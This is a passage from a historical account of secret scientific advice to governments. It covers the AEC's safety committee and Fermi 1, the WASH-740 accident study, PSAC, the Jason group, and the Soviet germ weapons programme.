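The committee's most famous opinion concerned Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, the head of Detroit Edison, led the group of companies behind it, the Power Reactor Development Company. Fermi 1 was to be a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. In June 1955 the committee found the site suitable in many respects but warned that the company's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally".

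An accident that November made the problem more urgent. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows down as the core heats up. In EBR-I, the AEC's small breeder reactor in Idaho, it sped up under some conditions. During an experiment to study this, the operator misunderstood an order and used a slow method of stopping the reactor instead of a fast one. The incident took two seconds, and part of the core melted. Scientists later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat and sped up the reaction.

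The committee met again on June 3, 1956, and sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager three days later. It called Fermi 1 a greater step beyond existing knowledge than any other industrial reactor of similar power. The members knew of nothing that proved the reactor unsafe, but they had "insufficient information" to be sure that it could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. They wanted proof that the EBR-I problem could not occur in the new design, and experiments on whether melted fuel could collect into a new critical mass, restart the chain reaction, and break open the containment building. They also urged the AEC to press ahead with EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that could serve as a prototype.

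The letter was unanimous and did not show how widely the members' opinions varied. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, said he was about 95 per cent confident that the proposed tests would settle the matter. Some colleagues were only 50 per cent confident. Brooks made his strongest argument for a prototype in a separate letter to the committee's secretary. He expected "serious surprises" from any technology this new, and thought many would be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that no list of planned experiments would reveal.

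### How the AEC withheld the letter

Outsiders learned of the unfavourable letter through a quarrel among the commissioners. On June 28 Lewis Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he intended to attend the ground-breaking for Fermi 1 on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit construction. The next day Thomas Murray, the commissioner who clashed with him most, read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee. Until then, hardly anyone outside the AEC and the company could have known to ask for the letter.

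Anderson demanded a copy of the letter on July 9. The AEC sent one on July 13 with a request to treat it as "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it the same day. Anderson wrote that people living near reactors had a right to know about the hazards. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

AEC officials argued that advisers would write less frankly if they expected publication, and Price worried that outsiders would misread a letter that was only one step in a longer discussion. Nobody claimed that publishing the letter would help an enemy. Price's worry has some force, because his own understanding of the letter had changed after he talked to the committee. But he had given the company a copy in mid-June. The company could therefore respond to the committee's doubts, which it did by amending its application on July 11, while the people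 who lived near the site could not find out what the doubts were.

On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit by three to one, with Murray against. Price's staff and the company agreed with the committee that nobody yet had enough information to guarantee safe operation, but the staff thought the answers would come during construction. The AEC issued a conditional permit on August 4, and the company would need a separate licence to operate the reactor. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the other commissioners refused.

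The AEC may not have rejected the committee's advice. The letter did not say whether to allow construction, and Brooks told Price that he did not know. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, wrote to his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against them and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". But McCullough was not very independent. Mazuzan and Walker describe him as both Price's deputy and the committee's chairman by the time of the hearings the next year.

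### Protests and the law of 1957

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. On August 31 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The unions were concerned about safety, but labour leaders also favoured publicly owned atomic power, and Democrats saw a chance to embarrass the Republican administration in an election year. The AEC granted a hearing but let construction continue. In October it released the letter and admitted that asking the Joint Committee to keep it confidential had been a mistake.

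The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and was the first public examination of a nuclear plant's safety. The unions asked for 73 documents, and three of their four lawyers refused to apply for security clearances to read them. The AEC declassified 58 of the documents in whole or in part, and said it would have done so eventually anyway. The unions had more trouble finding witnesses. Most of the people who understood fast reactors depended on the AEC for their work, and Price had warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to prosecution. The AEC later explained that he had meant something narrower, but no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions.

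Anderson meanwhile wanted the law to require publication of the committee's reports. Libby feared that good scientists would refuse to serve if their individual views might become public, and Price expected them to write more cautiously. McCullough polled his members, who agreed to let the Joint Committee see some past reports but mostly did not want this to become routine. Anderson got his way by attaching his reforms to the Price-Anderson Act, which provided government insurance for nuclear accidents beyond what private insurers would offer. The AEC disliked the reforms but badly wanted the insurance, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a power station near Chicago unless the insurance was provided.

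President Eisenhower signed the act on September 2, 1957. It gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a basis in law and required it to review every power reactor and publish its reports. The act also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The committee remained advisory. Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment barring the AEC from licensing a reactor if the committee's report was unfavourable, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it.

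The committee's early work under the new law shows no sign that publication silenced it. *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, a November 1957 report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concerned a 60-megawatt test reactor three miles from Sandusky, Ohio. Teller's old rule would have required an exclusion radius of about 2.4 miles, which left the town barely outside. The committee endorsed the site but suggested that a less populated one would have been better.

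In 1958 the committee considered a small power reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. The company estimated that in a severe accident a person staying at the edge of the site for eight hours could receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, 16 times the two-hour limit the AEC adopted in 1962. The committee thought this far too high. After reviewing possible changes, it approved the site on condition that the containment met a specified leakage rate and the exclusion area was enlarged. It admitted that this relaxed its earlier practice. The committee kept stating its doubts despite publication, but it also kept approving sites it had doubts about.

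### The Supreme Court and the 1966 accident

The unions took the Fermi 1 permit to court. They argued that the 1954 act required the AEC to find a reactor safe before construction began, because once a company had spent millions of dollars there would be irresistible pressure to let it operate. An appeals court agreed by two to one in June 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed it by seven to two on June 12, 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC could wait until the operating licence stage before definitely finding the reactor safe. Justice William Douglas objected that by then the momentum would favour the company.

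The Supreme Court did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had written to Anderson that Congress had left such questions to the AEC, and that the agency could make mistakes "which no one else can correct". The quality of the AEC's advice was therefore very important.

In 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the Enrico Fermi reactor start up gradually. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) dealt with a request to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat.

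On October 5, 1966, as operators raised the reactor's power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactive material escaped from the building. The zirconium came from a safety structure meant to keep melted fuel from collecting at the bottom of the reactor. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

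The accident only partly vindicated the letter of June 1956. Its cause was not the letter's main concern, that the reaction might speed up as the core got hotter. The melted fuel did not form a new critical mass or break the containment, so the company could fairly say that its defences had worked. Brooks's separate letter seems much more accurate, because a loose piece of metal is almost exactly the kind of trivial detail he had warned about. A full-scale prototype at a remote site, far from Detroit, might have revealed the problem.

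The June letter said that nobody had enough information in 1956 to guarantee the reactor's safety, and the AEC's staff and the company both agreed. The letter would have been right even if Fermi 1 had never had an accident.

### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

The AEC could say that its secrecy over Fermi 1 protected frank advice, but in medical research it sometimes kept secrets mainly because the truth would look bad. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the atomic bomb project injected 18 people with plutonium to study what it did in the body. In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate government radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. The committee published its findings in its *Final Report* (1995).

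*The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the inquiry's report that the Department of Energy (DOE) put online, covers the AEC's first months in 1947. The inquiry found that the AEC kept the plutonium injections secret because of concerns about public relations and legal liability, and evidently not for reasons directly related to national security. In a memo that April, the AEC told officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported when the inquiry released the memo.

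Officials at first applied the policy even more widely than intended. Reviewers were counting routine health checks on plant workers and accidental exposures to plutonium as human experiments, according to a May 1947 memo cited in the inquiry's notes, which DOE also published. A colonel replied that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. This narrower rule still hid the cases in which patients had the strongest reason to sue.

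The inquiry accepted that some information should stay secret, for example during an intense national crisis. But it found that the AEC had also kept secret some of its basic rules for deciding what to publish, according to the conclusions on DOE's site. Outsiders could not object to a rule against embarrassing the AEC if they did not know it existed. The American Institute of Physics reported that the inquiry recommended financial compensation where officials had concealed people's participation to avoid liability or embarrassment, even if the experiment had done no physical harm.

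### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

The AEC was also selective about publishing its own estimates of reactor accidents. In March 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, it sent the Joint Committee a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor with an electrical output of 100 to 200 megawatts, about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case it considered, half of the reactor's fission products escaped, which could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage.

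The authors also asked experts how likely such an accident was. Some refused to guess. Others gave odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the authors warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They nevertheless took the most pessimistic figure and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident:

100 × (1/100,000) × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year on average

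Across the US population, this came to a yearly risk of about one in 50 million for each person. That is a reassuring average of about three deaths a year, but the deaths would come all at once, in a single accident about every thousand years. If the guess about the odds was ten times too low, the accident would come about once a century.

WASH-740 was useful to the AEC because it showed why the industry needed government insurance. In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update it before Congress renewed the insurance law. Reactors had become several times larger, and working papers for the update put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee that a severe accident could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated but was less likely. The AEC did not publish the update, but it released the working papers in 1973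 under threat of a lawsuit.

The AEC reasonably worried that people would remember the number of deaths and forget that nobody could calculate the odds. But WASH-740 had the same weakness, and the AEC had released it with plenty of warnings. It could have released the new figures the same way. Instead, the public debate over renewing the insurance law went ahead without them, which seems hard to justify, since the law was about who would pay for this kind of accident.

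### The end of the AEC

Anderson had suggested in August 1956 that separate agencies handle promotion and regulation. Price and the AEC's general counsel replied that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good scientists and would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories. David Toll, who studied the question for the Joint Committee, found their argument fairly persuasive but expected it to weaken once commercial nuclear power was established.

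Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, when dozens of commercial reactors were running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and nuclear weapons. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards moved to the NRC, which, unlike the AEC, did not promote the reactors that the committee reviewed.

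## 1957 to 2026: The President's science advisers and the Jason group

The AEC's safety advisers had to work through the agency whose reactors they judged, but President Eisenhower gave another group of outside scientists more direct access to him. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, he moved a little-known advisory committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its first chairman, James Killian, also became his full-time science adviser.

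PSAC's 18 scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a study of US science advisers, they also supervised specialist panels with several hundred other scientists. Their main job was to give the president independent advice that could offset the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. The committee's existence was public, but its advice was confidential.

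Missile defence shows why the science advisers' direct access to the president mattered. In November 1957 the Army asked for about $6.7 billion to turn its antiaircraft missiles into a defence against nuclear missiles. The Air Force attacked the plan, and a few days later announced that it was developing its own system. A president who heard only from the armed services would have had to choose between two services that were each promoting their own system. PSAC told Eisenhower that the technology was inadequate, and he refused to deploy it. John Kennedy criticised him for this in the 1960 campaign, but changed his mind as president after his own science advisers explained the problem.

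Access to the president gave advisers less influence when he had political reasons to ignore them. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All but one opposed building a missile defence. Johnson went ahead after his likely opponent, Richard Nixon, threatened to make missile defence an election issue.

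When McNamara announced a "light" system against Chinese missiles that September, he named seven of these scientists and said they unanimously opposed a "heavy" system against the Soviet Union. *Advice and Dissent* points out that six of the seven had opposed the light system too. McNamara left this out, and his audience could not have known it because the scientists had advised in confidence.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

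PSAC had more success with biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in the spring of 1969, and on May 28 the White House ordered one. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies worked on it until November. A PSAC panel studied the question separately and recommended that the United States end its offensive programme, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. President Nixon therefore did not have to rely on the armed services' account of what their weapons could do.

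He also heard, indirectly, from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government on arms control since 1963 and had a security clearance. During one of Meselson's early visits to Fort Detrick, an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost was a reason for the United States to avoid them. It already had a huge nuclear arsenal, so it had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

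Meselson also worked in public, encouraging over 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, knew him from Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) says they got in touch about the review after meeting by chance at an airport. That September Meselson privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper among the key documents.

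The military case for germ weapons was weak. They took days to work and depended on the weather, and a contagious disease might spread to the attacker's own side. Nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. On November 25 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep some capability, but according to the Nixon Foundation the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

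The announcement left the status of toxins, the poisons that some bacteria and other organisms make, unsettled. The Army could argue that these were chemicals. But a factory that grows bacteria for their toxin looks much like one that grows them as weapons, so keeping toxins would have made the renunciation hard to believe. Meselson circulated another paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", in January 1970, and Nixon gave up toxin weapons in February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him alone with the second decision. That is probably too generous, since government agencies had also reviewed the question.

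Confidentiality let PSAC's panel examine how well the weapons worked without publishing a guide to them, and it let officials admit privately that a programme they had defended was not much use. But open criticism probably explains why the review happened when it did. Members of Congress had been attacking the whole chemical and biological programme since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Nixon accepted the panel's advice, which was fairly easy to take because American war plans did not depend on germ weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme in the 1970s, but the advisers were right that the United States could do without these weapons.

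### Public dissent and the end of PSAC

Nixon was much less pleased with his advisers on two other subjects. One was a planned supersonic airliner. A panel under Richard Garwin, the physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, reviewed it in 1969 at Nixon's request and was very critical. The White House kept the report secret. In April 1970 Lee DuBridge, the former GAC member who was now Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical. *Advice and Dissent* calls this an evident attempt to deceive Reuss. Environmental campaigners sued for the report, but by the time they got it, Congress had stopped funding the aircraft. Reuss found and released a report by another panel of Nixon's appointees, which had also generally judged the airliner unsound, according to American Heritage's *Here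 Comes Superplane*.

The other subject was missile defence again. In March 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a revised version of Johnson's system. Killian, Hans Bethe, Herbert York and other former advisers testified in the Senate against missile defence. When a senator asked Laird to name independent scientists who supported Safeguard, Laird promised a list, which had eight names. The Senate subcommittee invited four of them. Three testified, and none tried to answer the technical objections.

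The Pentagon also cited a confidential review by its own outside panel. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, suggested that the panel had endorsed Safeguard's equipment. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, replied that Foster's remarks implied recommendations "that in fact we did not make".

*Advice and Dissent* describes the dilemma this created for advisers, who had to decide whether officials wanted their advice or only wanted to "legitimize" a decision. If they stayed, officials could misuse their names, but if they resigned, the government lost their advice. PSAC members and former members who spoke out said they were speaking as private citizens, but the White House considered them disloyal.

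PSAC's members learned of the committee's end in the autumn of 1972, at a meeting called to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. "We've been fired," Luis Alvarez told Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the White House science office too. In *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) says he doesn't think missile defence alone was to blame. Under Kennedy the National Security Council had hired many more staff and taken over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. PSAC had moved into subjects such as food and the environment, where its answers were less clear-cut. The Vietnam War then made presidents distrust scientists.

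Still, the abolition showed that a confidential adviser who advised only the president had little protection. Congress had 60 days to object to Nixon's reorganisation and did nothing. Stever became part-time science adviser in July 1973 while still running the National Science Foundation.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In October 1972 Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which still governs most outside committees that advise the US government. An agency must write a charter for each committee, balance the points of view among its members and announce its meetings, which are normally open to the public.

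The act allows closed meetings for classified matters. The agency head must give written reasons for closing a meeting, and the committee must report on its work at least once a year, as far as secrecy allows. The public can therefore know that a cleared panel exists and is meeting, which makes it at most a shallow secret. In 1976 Congress stopped agencies from closing meetings solely to allow frank discussion, the reason the AEC had given for keeping its reactor advice private.

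The act has gaps. It exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sets up or uses. It also does little to stop an agency from choosing members who agree with it, because the requirement for "balance" is hard to enforce. Agencies generally treat Jason, the best-known group of scientists doing secret studies for the government, as outside the act because they hire it through a contractor.

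### How Jason works

Jason began around 1960 as a way to bring younger academic physicists into defence work. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the founders, named it after the hero of Greek myth because she thought the Pentagon's name, Project Sunrise, was dull. Members keep their university jobs and spend part of each summer on studies for government agencies. By 2019 they were producing 12 to 15 reports a year, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

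Jason's existing members choose new ones, so no official can fill the group with allies, but outsiders cannot easily check the members either. Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*, wrote that Jason did not publicise its membership, held closed meetings and produced mostly classified publications, and that its impact was "hard to assess". The few studies that have become public give a mixed picture.

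### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior official suggest that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then in Vietnam, so that the enemy would never know what to expect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Dyson and three other members of Jason were appalled and decided to study whether nuclear weapons would be useful there.

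In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), Dyson, Gomer and colleagues deliberately left moral questions aside. They considered only strikes on military targets near the fighting, and asked whether these would help the United States win. The study took the four of them a combined three months of work, and they called it "only a beginning".

They found that the main difficulty was locating the enemy. War games by military analysts had assumed large armies fighting intense battles within days, so nuclear weapons had plenty of targets and caused about 100 enemy casualties per strike. In Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under trees. In one American exercise, a fast reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over troops, trucks and other sample targets and spotted none of them.

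Nuclear weapons could block jungle trails by knocking down trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once". Dyson and colleagues guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men working for 30 days could clear:

50,000 × 10 × 30 = 15,000,000 feet, or about 2,800 miles

"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" concluded that even after several hundred large nuclear explosions, the enemy could reopen a substantial part of the trails in a month or two. Replacing the bombing campaign against North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

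American troops were much easier targets because they were concentrated in 14 bases. If the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with about 100 small nuclear weapons, a coordinated attack could essentially destroy the American ability to fight. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* reproduces the judgment that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

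Seymour Deitchman, a longtime defence analyst, said in 2003 that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the study. His account is some evidence that Jason improved policy. But Dyson and colleagues wrote that most military experts already opposed using the weapons, so the study probably gave existing opponents better arguments rather than changing many minds.

Secrecy helped them use classified war games, but it also caused trouble for Dyson. He recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that the list of Jason's report titles was not secret, so colleagues in France and Italy saw his name beside a title about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia but could not read the report. He said this "looked pretty bad". The public got the text only in 2003, after the Nautilus Institute, a research group, had waited 19 years for an answer to its request.

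### The sensor barrier

In the summer of 1966, scientists working with Jason also studied how to stop North Vietnam from moving troops and supplies into South Vietnam. They concluded that bombing the North had not measurably reduced its ability to fight in the South. They proposed instead that aircraft scatter small sensors along the jungle trails. The sensors would pick up footsteps and truck engines and radio the signals to a control centre, which would send aircraft to attack.

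Some of the scientists hoped that this barrier would replace the bombing of the North. The Pentagon built the sensor system but kept bombing, and used the sensors to direct a huge air campaign against the trails in Laos. Jason's work on the barrier mostly served the war policy. The Pentagon ignored the scientists' argument for the barrier, which the public could not read at the time.

The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that leaked in 1971, revealed Jason's part in it. Protesters disrupted members' lectures in Europe, and activists whose writings are in the Science for the People archive called Jason the clearest example of scientists serving a war that many of their colleagues thought criminal. Dyson maintained that a separate group called Jason East had done the barrier work. Outsiders had no good way to check this, or to learn that other members had argued against using nuclear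 weapons.

### Nuclear testing

In 1995 President Clinton had to decide whether the United States could safely accept a complete ban on nuclear tests. Drell chaired the Jason panel that studied the question, and Dyson and Garwin were members. In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues examined the evidence on each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep, and asked whether further underground tests would add much to it. They concluded that the country could maintain its weapons without tests. They dated their unclassified summary August 3, and the government cleared it for release the next day. On August 11 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions.

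The timing was convenient for Clinton, and critics noticed that Drell had changed his mind. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* pointed out that he had led a study in 1990 that reached the opposite conclusion, and had stood by it in 1992. It also noted that Jason's panel thought very small tests could still add some confidence, and that unexpected problems might force the country to leave the treaty. Drell may have had a good reason to change his mind, since in 1990 the government was still considering safer new designs that would need testing. The Jason study both informed Clinton's policy and supported it, but opponents could at least dispute the summary because it was public.

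### Plutonium ageing

Jason's studies of plutonium show how much power a sponsor has over an independent panel. The pit of a nuclear weapon is a shell of plutonium that conventional explosives squeeze to start the chain reaction. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. If old pits become unreliable, the United States needs expensive factories to make new ones. In 2006 Jason found that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years.

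The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the weapons, wants to make at least 80 new pits a year. In 2018 a Senate committee asked for another Jason study. NNSA, Jason and the committee's staff agreed that the task was too big for one summer, so in 2019 Jason wrote only a short letter with a classified appendix, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. Jason saw no "impending issues" with the weapons but urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". In its instructions, NNSA had treated the factories as already settled by asking what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". This gave Jason little encouragement to ask whether the factories were necessary, though it may well have recommended them anyway.

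Congress later ordered a fuller study. Its unclassified summary, Jason's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is dated March 25. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the new factories, asked for the summary, and NNSA blacked out the entire text. The Union's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) suggested that NNSA might be suppressing science that did not support its programme. The exemption marked on the blacked-out summary covers internal government deliberations, not classified information.

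According to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026), NNSA released the text on August 7 but withheld the full report. Jason had found that the plutonium was "aging slowly" and that the changes so far did "not call into question present weapons performance". It still wanted the ability to make pits, but with noticeably less urgency than in the 2019 letter, saying this ability "may be needed to provide options" if problems appeared.

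The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) took the summary as proof that ageing posed no risk to existing weapons. That slightly overstates the finding, because Jason wrote about present performance and wanted several more years of experiments before anyone predicted the future. Still, the summary gives little support for rushing, and nothing in it obviously needed to be secret. NNSA at first withheld the summary, which complicated its case, although it had sent Congress the more favourable letter.

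### Cancellation and rescue

Jason's independence has also caused trouble with its sponsors. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then funded the group, wanted to appoint three members. Jason refused, and the Pentagon moved the group's contract to the office in charge of research and engineering.

In March 2019 that office cancelled plans for a new contract two days before the old one expired. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, explains that this threatened the whole group because any government agency could order a Jason study through the contract. Customers included the CIA and the Census Bureau. Jason cost about $7 million a year. The Pentagon offered to pay for a single study instead of a new contract, and told Defense News that it needed only one and that the change made "the most economic sense".

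Not everyone thought the loss would be serious. A former intelligence official told Defense News that the one Jason study they had come across in over a decade "didn't really represent reality". Others had found the group very good value. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms control official, said he had paid Jason $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium" bomb, which was supposed to fit the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. Jason's members found fatal flaws, and Congress soon killed the project. Secrecy makes it hard to know which experience was more typical.

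NNSA gave Jason temporary funding in April 2019, and that December Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group. The Pentagon then requested no money for it in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Congress had not tried to save PSAC, but several members of Congress relied on Jason's studies and defended it.

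By May 2026 the group had about 70 members and met at least four times a year, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a contract notice. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, managed Jason under a contract due to expire that August, and the Pentagon was looking for organisations to take on the next contract. HigherGov (2026) also lists a one-year order for MITRE's support, worth up to $7.0 million and running until February 28, 2027. The research and engineering office, which had tried to drop Jason in 2019, placed the order.

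## 1973 to 1998: Secret germ weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and South Africa

American science advisers helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. Within about two years, leading Soviet scientists gave their own government the opposite advice, which it followed.

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was doing so badly that the military command reportedly considered ending it, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and although Lysenko lost power in 1964, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

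### The scientists' memorandum

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted to catch up with the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on the new genetics. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, named three other prominent scientists behind the memorandum in lecture slides from 2013. He called the motive "parochial", because the scientists were competing for money for molecular genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

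On this account the memorandum was partly a request for research funding, but the evidence is thin. The Russian government still keeps the documents secret, and Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the memorandum, had never read it but had heard about it from friends in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Zilinskas concedes that the remark about medicines may be apocryphal. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate, though they may well have overrated a fellow scientist's influence.

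Ovchinnikov also had an important ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's germ weapons work and needed an answer to the officers who wanted to close it. The General Staff had the final say on new weapons, and Ovchinnikov probably gave Smirnov the argument he needed to persuade them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was unlikely to examine the argument closely. A former Soviet general recalled that Brezhnev left military matters to the defence minister, and that he trembled when an exercise required him to make a decision about nuclear weapons.

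### The council and Biopreparat

In 1972 the government set up a secret body to plan the work, the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) lists the council's members as representatives of the defence, health and agriculture ministries, the military industries and the Academy of Sciences. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Aleksey Kosygin, approved the members. The virologist Viktor Zhdanov, one of the scientists behind the memorandum, chaired the council. Wikipedia's *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)* says that Ovchinnikov was also a member and that the council's code name was a post office box number.

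The council was very unlikely to restrain the programme, because its chairman had helped to propose it and the three ministries and the Academy all had institutes taking part. The list of members does not include the foreign ministry, which had to assure other countries that the Soviet Union was obeying the new treaty against germ weapons.

That treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and which came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that Britain's original draft would also have banned research and allowed inspections, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The treaty therefore gave foreign inspectors no way to check what the council approved.

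In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to carry out the council's programmes. It had about 40 research and production sites, some of which made medicines and vaccines. But the defence ministry paid for it and a lieutenant general ran it. Its scientists genetically engineered bacteria to resist several antibiotics. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, and its reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons a year.

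Each institute had cover stories, which officials called legends. Local people heard that the institute did civilian work, while people with a low clearance heard that it also did secret research on defence against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the research was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

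It is unclear how many of the others worked it out. Zilinskas (2006) writes in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that most of the staff did not know the purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, the council's deputy chairman, thought that only a child could have failed to guess. Even scientists who guessed had little information on which to base an objection. Biopreparat's scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. When *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force, it did not print the articles that contained the ban. KGB officers told the scientists that the United States was doing the same work, but never showed them any evidence.

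The programme was a secret from most of the Soviet government, even at high levels. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners about strategy, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes the researchers produced.

Ovchinnikov was right that genetic engineering could produce more dangerous germs, but it is unclear whether these were useful to the Soviet Union. In 1990 its stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified, and its bombers and spray tanks could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no clear account of whom the military planned to attack, or when. In his slides, he raises the possibility of an acquisition programme "run amok".

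### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

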